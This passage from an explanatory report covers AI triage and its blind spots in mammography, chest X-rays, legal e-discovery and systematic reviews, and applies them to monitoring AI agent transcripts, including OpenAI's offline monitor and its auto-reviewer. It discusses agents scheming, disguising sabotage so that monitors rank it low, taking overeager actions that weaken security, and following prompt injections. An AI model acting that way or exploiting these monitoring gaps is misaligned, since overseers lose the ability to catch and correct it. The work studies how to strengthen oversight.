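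The average wait over all scans is still 54 minutes. An urgent scan that the AI fails to flag waits about 66 minutes, 12 minutes longer than without the AI and ten times as long as a flagged scan. If the AI flags 90% of urgent scans, their average wait falls to 12.5 minutes, but the 10% it misses account for more than half of their total waiting time.

Unflagged scans are delayed more when the workload is heavier. At 9.5 scans an hour, an unflagged scan waits 141 minutes, compared with 114 minutes without AI. Flagging more scans catches more of the urgent ones, but the urgent scans that the AI still misses wait longer. If the AI flags half the scans in the original example, an unflagged scan waits 98 minutes.

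These delays matter less if a person eventually reads the scan properly. Woznitza and colleagues compared the 558 people in their trial who turned out to have lung cancer, combining the days with and without reordering:

| AI's result | Reader's report | People | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
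| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

When the reader reported something abnormal, the AI's result made no statistically significant difference to the delay. The long delays occurred when readers reported the X-ray as normal. Some of those cancers may have been invisible on the X-ray, so the table doesn't measure how much delay readers' mistakes caused. It does suggest that a low AI score is a fairly small problem as long as someone still reads the scan and spots the abnormality.

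The queueing example assumes that the radiologist reads every scan with the same care, however long the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that a rational reviewer wouldn't. In their model of people checking AI drafts, the reviewer skips any draft whose chance of containing an error is below

π* = θ/(κ*K*)

where θ is the cost of delaying everyone else in the queue, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and *K* is the cost of an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, which raises the threshold. Drafts above it get (1/κ) × ln(π/π*) hours of checking, where π is the draft's own risk, so they get less attention too.

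In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common. Checking them takes time, the queue grows, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would get about 19 minutes of checking before the change and none after. The model describes what a reviewer who weighs the risk of error against checking time would do, and Bartolucci and Vivo don't test it on real reviewers. But if people behave even roughly this way, a ranking becomes a filter under heavy load, with a cutoff that nobody chose and that changes with the workload.

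### One reader instead of two

In Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could reduce this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that scans scored 1 to 9 went to one reader and scans scored 10 went to two. The AI also helped readers detect suspicious findings.

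*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% less reading work. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found rates of 6.1 and 5.1. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

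Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always an improvement. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did, but they didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

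Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had 98.5% of healthy women correctly cleared. This is strong evidence that an organization can cut its reading by nearly half without losing accuracy. But the AI both decided how many people read each scan and helped them read it, so the trial can't show which change produced the gain. Every scan also still had a human reader, so a monitoring team could copy the design only if it had time to read every transcript once, and the team with 10,000 transcripts has time to read only 200.

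The choice of cutoff also depends on which cancers a program counts. *Performance across different versions* compares two versions of an AI with a ten-point score on data from Norway's screening program. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version gave it to 93.5% of the screening cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers weren't visible at the time of the scan, so no reader could have caught them. But a team that measures its monitor's recall only on problems its reviewers caught will probably overestimate it.

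### Leaving normal scans unread

The largest study bearing on rule-out is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists read all the scans, and researchers then worked out what would have happened if some had been left unread. The AI tagged 57% of the scans as normal. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software that displayed the tags, so the study wasn't randomized, and the researchers had to adjust for those choices.

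At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the women, and readers found 1,679 cancers among them. Only 20 of these were in scans that the AI had tagged as normal. Leaving all the scans tagged as normal unread would have missed 0.08 cancers per 1,000 women screened. Compared with standard reading, radiologists would still have found an estimated 16.7% more cancers, down from 17.6%, and 15% fewer women would have had to come back for further tests.

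*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports on a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that compared standard double reading with an AI strategy on the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy counted low-risk scans as normal without a human reading them and sent the rest to two readers with AI support. It cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but it also raised the share of women called back for further tests from 4.8% to 5.5%.

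The strategy missed 11 cancers, or about 0.35 per 1,000 women, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI. These misses are counterfactual harms, meaning harms that standard reading would have avoided, though in ten of the 11 cases only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer.

Leaving scans unread can't find cancers, so the overall gain of about 30 cancers found must have come from the AI's help with the scans people read. A program could keep that help and have people read the low-risk scans too. In Córdoba, this would have meant roughly 40,000 more readings to find at most 11 more cancers, or one for every 3,600 readings. The case for leaving those scans unread depends on whether radiologists could do more good with that time.

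The English reordering trial gives a rough estimate of what rule-out would miss on chest X-rays. The AI classified the X-rays of 55 people with lung cancer as normal. Readers had also reported 33 of these as normal, but had reported the other 22 as abnormal. Leaving all 55 unread would have lost those 22 abnormal reports, about 0.24 per 1,000 X-rays, though some of them may have concerned something other than the cancer.

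Developers can choose a stricter cutoff for ruling out abnormalities. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognized only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, a filter with those rates would miss at most about one abnormal X-ray and spare radiologists from reading 252 to 603 normal ones. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal X-rays at 1% to 20%, so the same filter could miss 0.1 to 2 abnormal X-rays per 1,000 scans.

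### When there is almost nothing to find

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this effect in a breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all scans showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, so half the scans they read showed cancer.

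The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the service had missed. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew the session was part of a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real.

The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session. By the signal detection formulas used for the word-puzzle experiment, the radiologists' threshold for reporting a cancer fell from 0.16 in normal work to −0.28 in the session, while their sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.79. They were both more willing to report a cancer and better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The split between threshold and sensitivity is only approximate, because the difference in false alarms wasn't statistically significant.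 The gain in sensitivity fits the explanation in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and often never look at the target.

Sorting makes targets more common in one group and rarer in the other. In the German study, radiologists found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 scans overall. The rate was 14 per 1,000 among scans without a normal tag and 0.17 per 1,000, or one in about 5,800, among scans tagged normal. A filter gives readers only the group with more targets. A ranking gives them that group first, then a long stretch with almost no targets, so readers are likely to be least alert where the AI's misses are. In the transcript example, 40 of the top 200 items are bad, compared with only ten of the other 9,800.

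How much a filter helps alertness depends on how common the targets become. Evans and colleagues thought that raising the share of cancers from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to affect their radiologists. The German tags raised the share from 0.6% to 1.4% in the untagged group, which probably isn't enough to matter either. A monitor that raises the share of bad transcripts from 0.5% to 20% could have a larger effect.

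Removing normal scans also has drawbacks. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose their sense of what one looks like, and that a workload of only difficult cases is more tiring. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back in at random.

Making people more alert to rare targets has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was including bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms. A review team could try something similar by planting known bad transcripts among the low-scoring ones and telling reviewers afterward which they missed.

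### What readers do with a scan marked normal

German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with a normal tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Part of the difference may be that the normal-tagged scans were easier to read, and Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times without the AI. But the software also offered a separate list of only normal-tagged scans, almost none of which showed cancer, so that radiologists could read them faster. Some radiologists read all of these in one batch and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases.

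Readers may have missed more cancers as a result. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged scans when at least one reader could see the tags (20 in 154,891), compared with 0.23 per 1,000 when neither could (25 in 107,164). With so few cancers, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty. Differences between radiologists could also have contributed, since they read different numbers of scans in each group. Readers who could see the tags called back slightly more of these women for further tests, 1.2% compared with 1.1%, so they weren't simply accepting the AI's normal tags.

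If the gap is real, the rule-out simulation is too optimistic, because it compares unread scans with scans that people read quickly, knowing the AI had tagged them as normal. At the higher rate, readers would have found about 36 cancers among those scans instead of 20.

The same software handled suspicious scans differently. It displayed an alert and marked the area of concern only after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. This is encouraging real-world evidence for having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's verdict. The radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

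### What regulators allow

Regulators treat changing the order of scans differently from leaving some unread. In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a product that alerts radiologists to breast scans that may need earlier reading (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*). By contrast, ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers using its product for rule-out. Nash and colleagues explain that UK law requires a human to sign off on every report, so hospitals can't leave X-rays to an AI alone. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

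The European Union has begun to allow rule-out. The company Oxipit received the first certification for an AI that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. In September 2026, Vara, which makes the software in the German study, announced the first such certification for screening mammograms. At least one radiologist must still read every scan that the AI doesn't classify as normal. According to MedTech Dive, Vara said a system for supervising its AI helped it meet the EU's requirement for continuous human oversight. Under this approach, a person oversees the process without reading each scan.

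TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that the supervising system tracks each site's equipment, settings, cancer detection and callbacks, and can automatically return all scans to radiologists. This monitoring could catch a broken scanner or a sudden change in the AI's scores, but it is less likely to catch a modest rise in missed cancers. A site that screens 20,000 women a year and finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 will find about 134, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 12. If the filter's misses tripled from 0.08 to 0.24 per 1,000, the site would find only about three fewer cancers a year.

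Nash and colleagues therefore recommend that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays an AI reports as normal. When misses are rare, the sample has to be large to find any. At the miss rate in the German study, a random sample of 1,000 normal-tagged mammograms would contain no detectable cancer about 84% of the time.

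## Checking the items nobody read: lessons from document review

Lawyers have long had to vouch for documents they never read. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents on a subject, and the other must make a reasonable search for them. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) recounts an early study in which lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches for 51 requests until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found about 20%. Roughly 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results looked good to the people reading them.

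Scientists who write systematic reviews, which aim to gather every study on a question, face the same problem. Their database searches can return thousands of abstracts, but perhaps only a few dozen belong in the review. Both professions now use AI to decide what people read, and both have worked out ways to estimate what they missed.

### Cutting once or reranking while reading

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, distinguish two ways to organize the work. In a two-phase review, people label some documents, and a classifier, meaning a program that learns from labeled examples, scores the rest. A cutoff then determines which documents go to the reviewers, so this is a filter. In a one-phase review, the classifier keeps learning and reordering the documents until people stop reading. The best-known version is continuous active learning, which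 Cormack and Grossman's 2015 paper sets out roughly as follows:

1. Start with one relevant document, or write an imaginary one from the request.
2. Add 100 random documents, label them irrelevant for the moment, and train the classifier.
3. Read the highest-scoring unread document and label it.
4. Retrain on all the labels so far, with 100 new random documents, and read the next batch. Each batch is about 10% larger than the last.
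5. Repeat until the review has found enough relevant documents.

In the transcript example, once a reviewer marks one transcript as showing a faked test result, similar transcripts move up the queue. This gives reviewers more influence over what they see next than a fixed score would.

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared this method with one-time training in simulations of eight legal reviews. The collections held between about 294,000 and 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.9% were relevant. The simulated reviewer used labels from earlier reviews, including their mistakes. The table shows how many thousands of documents the reviewer had to read to reach 75% recall, counting those used for training. In the two middle columns, the reviewer labeled the documents the classifier was least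 sure about.

| Review | Continuous | One-time training, ideal amount | One-time training, 2,000 documents | Random training, ideal amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 |
| 202 | 11 | 12 | 34 | 26 |
| 203 | 6 | 6 | 43 | 99 |
| 207 | 11 | 13 | 55 | 35 |
| A | 11 | 12 | 210 | 85 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 119 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 18 | 18 | 60 | 37 |
| Total | 75 | 83 | 763 | 365 |

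One-time training did almost as well with the ideal amount of training, but finding that amount took hindsight. With 2,000 training documents, the reviewer had to read about ten times as much in total. The main advantage of continuous learning is that nobody has to decide when the classifier is good enough.

It still needs a good starting point. When the first 1,000 documents in review 203 were chosen at random instead of by keyword search, only two of them were relevant, and the reviewer had to read 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. One-time training can also cause a classifier to miss relevant documents of a particular type. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, and there is a 37% chance that none of them would be relevant. The classifier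 might then score all spreadsheets low.

### Language models as screeners

A language model can screen abstracts with no labeled examples, using only the review's criteria. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from nearly perfect to poor.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a workflow called otto-SR on 32,357 records from five reviews. It caught 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level human screeners, and both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. On 12 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes rigorous reviews of medical evidence, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies and found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. A filter that misses 3% of the relevant items may therefore miss fewer than people who read everything.

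Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, were much less encouraged. They had GPT-5 rank 144,120 abstracts from 25 Cochrane reviews. The top 15% contained 425 of the 535 papers that reported a study's main results, so a cutoff there would have missed 110. People would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to reach all 535. The researchers also tried ASReview, a program that uses continuous active learning, on ten of the reviews. After up to 500 abstracts per review, it had not yet presented 46 of the 419 papers that belonged in them.

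The two studies measure different things. One badly ranked paper can force people to read almost everything, but it barely affects average recall. This difference doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5's ranking left a fifth of the main papers below the 15% mark. Recall also depends a good deal on the model and instructions. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, two models had a recall of 90% to 100% across five reviews, while a third had 77% to 89%. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening*, 515 prompts tested on open models had an average recall of 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Newer models may do better, but a team can't assume that its filter will have the recall someone else measured.

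### Stopping rules

A stopping rule turns a ranking into a filter, with a cutoff that people set while reading instead of beforehand.

The simplest rules are heuristics, such as stopping after a set number of irrelevant items in a row. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that used ASReview on 35,353 records. The team stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row, leaving about 32,500 unread. When it checked the reference lists of the studies it had included, it found more relevant studies among the unread records.

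A longer run wouldn't reliably solve this. Kempny and colleagues simulated 35,000 screenings of five datasets. The longest gap between two relevant records averaged 31% of one dataset, or about 900 of its 2,873 records, but 2% of another. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 stopping methods on 81 datasets, and rules based on runs of irrelevant records had an average recall of only 34% to 35%. That average includes some settings that may have been too lax for a careful team to choose. But the researchers also saw relevant records stop appearing and then resume, which they suspect happens when the ranking reaches a new cluster of them. In a monitoring queue, a long run of harmless transcripts might mean only that the team has finished reviewing the kinds of fault it already knew about.

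Statistical rules specify a target recall and a confidence level. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed one that calculates how unlikely the latest results would be if the review had missed its target. Suppose a team has found 38 bad transcripts in the first 2,000 of 10,000 and wants to be 95% confident of 95% recall.

1. If recall is below 95%, there are at least 41 bad transcripts in total, so at least three remain among the other 8,000.
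2. If the team reads *m* of those 8,000 at random, the chance of finding none of the three is about (1 − *m*/8,000)³.
3. This chance falls below 5% when *m* is about 5,050. If the team finds nothing in that many, it can stop.

If the target were 80% recall, the team would have missed it only if at least ten bad transcripts remained, and reading about 2,070 transcripts without finding a bad one would be enough.

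The rule treats ranked items as if they came in random order. This is usually cautious, because a working ranking brings relevant items forward sooner than chance would. In the simulations by Repke and colleagues, the rule was the only method that never stopped short of its target. With a target of 95%, however, reviewers who had reached it read an average of 34% of the remaining records before stopping. One of the researchers helped invent the rule. The simulations also excluded datasets in which less than about 1% of records were relevant, so they don't cover faults as rare as those in the transcript example. The random-order assumption fails if the ranking places some bad items lower than chance would, as it might if an agent disguised its sabotage as routine work.

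Drawing a random sample at the start avoids this assumption but can take far more reading. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021), estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, the team would have to read about 38,500. At the 0.5% rate in the transcript example, it would have to read about 77,000 transcripts, nearly eight times as many as it has.

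Many teams also misuse such a sample by checking their estimated recall after every batch and stopping as soon as it reaches the target, which makes them more likely to stop when the estimate is too high by chance. Lewis and colleagues show that in a simple case with ten relevant documents in the sample and a recall target of 50%, stopping this way gives an expected recall of only about 45%. They propose calculating in advance how many of the sampled relevant documents the review must find before it can stop.

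Another option is to drop the recall target. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) instead weighs the value of further reading against its cost, so an oversight team could read for longer where a missed item might be sabotage than where it would be a formatting error.

### Auditing the unread remainder

However a team decides when to stop reading, it can check the documents it didn't read. Lawyers call the share of those documents that are relevant "elusion", and they estimate it with an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the unread documents.

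Suppose a fraction *p* of the remainder is bad and an auditor reads *n* random items. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the sample would have contained at least one bad item more than 95% of the time.

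If the team reads 1,000 of its 9,800 unread transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the upper bound is 0.3%, so the review could have missed up to about 29 bad transcripts. If reviewers caught 40 bad transcripts in the original 200, recall could be as low as 40/69, or 58%. The audit would take five times as much reading as the review. In the running example, the unread transcripts include ten bad ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about a third of the time. If the sample did contain one, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*, which corresponds to 46 misses.

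The formula slightly overstates the possible misses when the sample is a large part of the pile, but correcting for this helps little when a single miss matters. If only one bad transcript remained, the team would have to read 9,310 of the 9,800 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A run of 100 irrelevant records is also weak evidence. Even if those 100 had been a random sample, by the same formula there could still have been nearly 1,000 relevant studies among the 32,500 the team didn't read.

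A low elusion rate can also be misleading. Ten misses among 9,800 transcripts is an elusion rate of 0.1%, yet those ten are a fifth of all the bad transcripts. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. In the transcript example, this could reveal bad transcripts that a reviewer read and wrongly cleared.

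### Getting more from a small sample

A team that can't read 1,000 extra transcripts at once can pool smaller samples. If it reads a random 50 of one day's 9,800 unread transcripts and finds no misses, there could still be 588 that day. After 20 days with the same result, it has read 1,000 transcripts, and there could be 588 misses among all 196,000, or about 29 per day. Pooling improves the estimate of the average rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of misses that might already have accumulated.

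Pooling daily samples can hide a day with an unusually high rate of harm. If 2% of that day's unread transcripts were harmful, a sample of 50 would miss them all 36% of the time. Pooling also works only while the agent, its tasks and the monitor stay much the same.

The team can also use stratified sampling, dividing the remainder into groups and sampling some more heavily. Suppose eight of the ten misses are among the 800 transcripts just below the cutoff, and two are among the other 9,000. A uniform sample of 1,000 would find one miss on average, but sampling 500 from each group would find about five. To estimate the total number of misses, the team weights each miss it finds, as in inverse propensity weighting. A miss near the cutoff counts as 800/500 = 1.6, and one from the lower group counts as 9,000/500 = 18. Cormack and Grossman estimated recall this way in some of their legal simulations.

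The drawback is less certainty about the transcripts with the lowest scores. A uniform sample would include about 918 transcripts from the lower group, and if all were clean, there could still be up to about 29 misses in that group. If reviewers read only 500 and all were clean, there could be up to 54. Sampling near the cutoff is a good way to find ordinary errors in the monitor's scoring, but a team worried about agents that disguise their actions should keep more of its sample for transcripts the monitor scored as clearly harmless.

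### What an audit cannot catch

An audit finds only the faults that the auditor recognizes. In 2026, the law firm Redgrave reported that a generative AI tool had found 88% of the relevant documents in a collection about the opioid industry, compared with 64% for a process using an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found that most of this gap came from the older process's junior reviewers, who had to approve a document before it counted. They had rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant. Without their review, the older tool had found 97% of the relevant documents, though it had selected about three quarters of the collection.

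If an auditor recognizes a fraction *s* of bad items, the upper bound becomes 3/(*sn*). When *s* is 66% and the auditor finds nothing bad in 1,000 items, the upper bound is about 45 misses instead of 29. The legal figure reflects disagreement more than clear error, since the expert also rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had accepted. But auditors may do worse on an elusion sample because bad items are so rare in it, as radiologists did when only about 1% of scans showed cancer. Planting known bad transcripts in the sample would let the team estimate *s*, but only for faults it knows about, and a larger sample won't reveal a fault that nobody can recognize.

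The result also applies only to the filter the team audited. *Batch Size Effects on Mid-2025 State-of-the-Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different numbers of abstracts per prompt, from a set of 790 that included 93 relevant ones. GPT-5 mini's recall was 88% with 200 abstracts per prompt and 48% with 400, so its misses rose from about 11 to about 48. Its output was still correctly formatted, and the criteria and the rest of the prompt were unchanged. A team that audited the filter at 200 abstracts per prompt and then switched to 400 to save money would underestimate how many relevant abstracts it was missing if it relied on the earlier audit.

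A cutoff can also move without anyone changing a setting. If 20,000 transcripts arrive one week instead of 10,000 and the team still reads the top 200, a transcript will usually need a higher score to reach a reviewer. The team then needs a new sample from that week's unread transcripts, because the earlier audit didn't cover the ones that now fall just below the cutoff.

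## How AI developers decide which agent actions a person reviews

A company that runs AI agents gets new transcripts every minute, unlike lawyers auditing their unread documents, who sample from a fixed collection. By the time someone reads a transcript, the agent may already have deleted files. The company can have an AI check risky actions before they run, or check whole transcripts afterward, when there is more evidence of what the agent was doing. OpenAI does both, and has published enough about each system to show where the sorting happens.

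### Checking transcripts afterward

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents after they have acted. A monitor reads the transcript of an agent's work and assigns it a severity level, and transcripts rated moderate or above go to people for review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that about 1,000 moderate alerts, from tens of millions of transcripts over five months, went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its developers.

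A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, and staff testing the system triggered many of them. The severity levels rank alerts into only a few tiers, and the cutoff at "moderate" turns that ranking into a filter.

A single severity level can conflate how bad a behavior would be with how likely it is to have happened. Suppose one transcript has a 2% chance of containing sabotage that would cost $1 million to repair, while another certainly contains a minor rule violation that cost $500. The expected cost is $20,000 for the first and $500 for the second. A monitor that assigns the level based on the most likely interpretation of each transcript would still rank the first below the second.

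The March account's main evidence about what the monitor misses is that it flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Breast-screening AI likewise looked much better when tested on cancers that radiologists had found than on those that surfaced between screenings.

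The lack of top-level alerts is ambiguous too, because it could mean either that nothing that serious happened or that the monitor missed it. A random sample could rule out only widespread failure. If 1,000 transcripts sampled from 20 million contained no misses, the 3/*n* bound would still allow up to about 60,000 misses overall.

### Approving actions before they run

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in one part of the disk and run local commands. It needs the user's approval for anything else. The OpenAI paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes having a second AI agent decide instead, based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap,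 not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval.

The researchers illustrate the system with 10,000 actions:

| Step | What happens | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox rules | 9,280 actions run inside the sandbox | 720 |
| AI reviewer | It approves 713 | 7 |
| Agent tries again | It finds a safer way to continue in 4 cases | 3 |
| User | The agent stops and asks | 3 |

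Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user. Auto-review has two filters and no ranking. The sandbox applies fixed rules, much like the recruitment tool that screened out only applicants who didn't meet the mandatory requirements. The AI reviewer then makes the judgments the user used to make.

The user sees only the three cases that the reviewer rejected and the agent could not work around. The cases where the reviewer is most likely to have made a dangerous mistake would be among the 713 it approved, so a user who responds to all three learns almost nothing about which actions the reviewer wrongly approved.

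To measure false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. At that rate it would reject six or seven of 720 such requests, about as many as it rejected in the illustration. So most of its rejections probably block actions that a user would have allowed. Some of those users may have been wrong, since the researchers also found that people approve commands they don't understand, and that a sizable minority had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. A false alarm does little harm here, because the reviewer explains its decision and the agent finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time.

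To measure how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions, the researchers used mostly invented cases, because such actions are too rare in OpenAI's traffic. The reviewer rejected 90.3% of overeager actions, such as weakening a security setting that the user hadn't asked the agent to touch. It rejected 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, which is when an agent follows malicious instructions in text from an outside source, such as a web page. The 99.3% figure covers only three kinds of attack, and it drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers said that most of the additional misses weren't serious and that they themselves often agreed with the reviewer's decision.

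These figures don't measure how much counterfactual harm the system does, because nobody gave users the same cases. If a user who faces 720 requests would have approved nearly all the dangerous ones, a reviewer that stops 90% of them is a large improvement. But a careful user might have caught some of the 10% that the reviewer misses.

### Why most alerts are harmless

Rare harm makes false alarms the main limit on any monitor that sends items to people. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. Suppose *H* of *N* transcripts are harmful, the monitor's recall is *r*, and people can read *B* transcripts. The harmful transcripts it catches take up *rH* of those places, so the highest false-alarm rate the team can afford is

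(*B* − *rH*) / (*N* − *H*)

For the team with 10,000 transcripts and a budget of 200, a recall of 80% gives:

| Harmful transcripts | Caught | Places left for false alarms | Highest affordable false-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 160 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 4 | 196 | 1.96% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 199.2 | 1.99% | 0.4% |

As harm becomes rarer, the highest false positive rate that reviewers can handle approaches *B*/*N*, the share of transcripts they can read, which is 2% here. Precision falls sharply, and better recall can't prevent this. If only five transcripts were harmful and all five were flagged, 195 of the 200 that people read would still be harmless.

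OpenAI's March system had to be far more selective. It produced 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of transcripts. If there were 20 million transcripts, that would be 0.005% of them. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would have sent about two million transcripts to people for review.

Low precision may be acceptable, since stopping one act of sabotage is worth reading 50 harmless transcripts. But it may also make reviewers more likely to miss the harmful transcripts, just as radiologists were more likely to miss cancers when cancers were rare.

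A monitor's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that whoever builds the test decides how common harm is in it. A monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 90% if half the test transcripts are harmful, but under 5% in the running example, where 50 of 10,000 are harmful. The paper therefore caps the false-alarm rate at 10% and compares how many harmful transcripts each monitor catches.

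### Monitors that can't meet any reasonable budget

A team can usually reduce false alarms by raising the cutoff, but only up to the highest score the monitor ever assigns. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested score transcripts from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives 63% of harmless transcripts its highest score, no cutoff can flag anything without also flagging that 63%. The researchers call this share the saturation floor.

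Researchers tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some, a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others an agent had followed a prompt injection. One monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the requests. Within the 10% limit, it caught 95.6% of the harmful split-up tasks, but the lowest false-alarm rate it could reach on prompt injections was 63%, and a simpler version could get no lower than 86%. A monitor that read the same conversation but judged the agent's current action caught 94.3% of the split-up tasks and 99.7% of the injections.

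Switching from a filter to a ranking wouldn't solve this. If 63% of the 9,950 harmless transcripts get the same top score as all 50 harmful ones, about 6,300 transcripts tie for first place. A team that read 200 of them would find one or two harmful ones on average, hardly better than reading at random.

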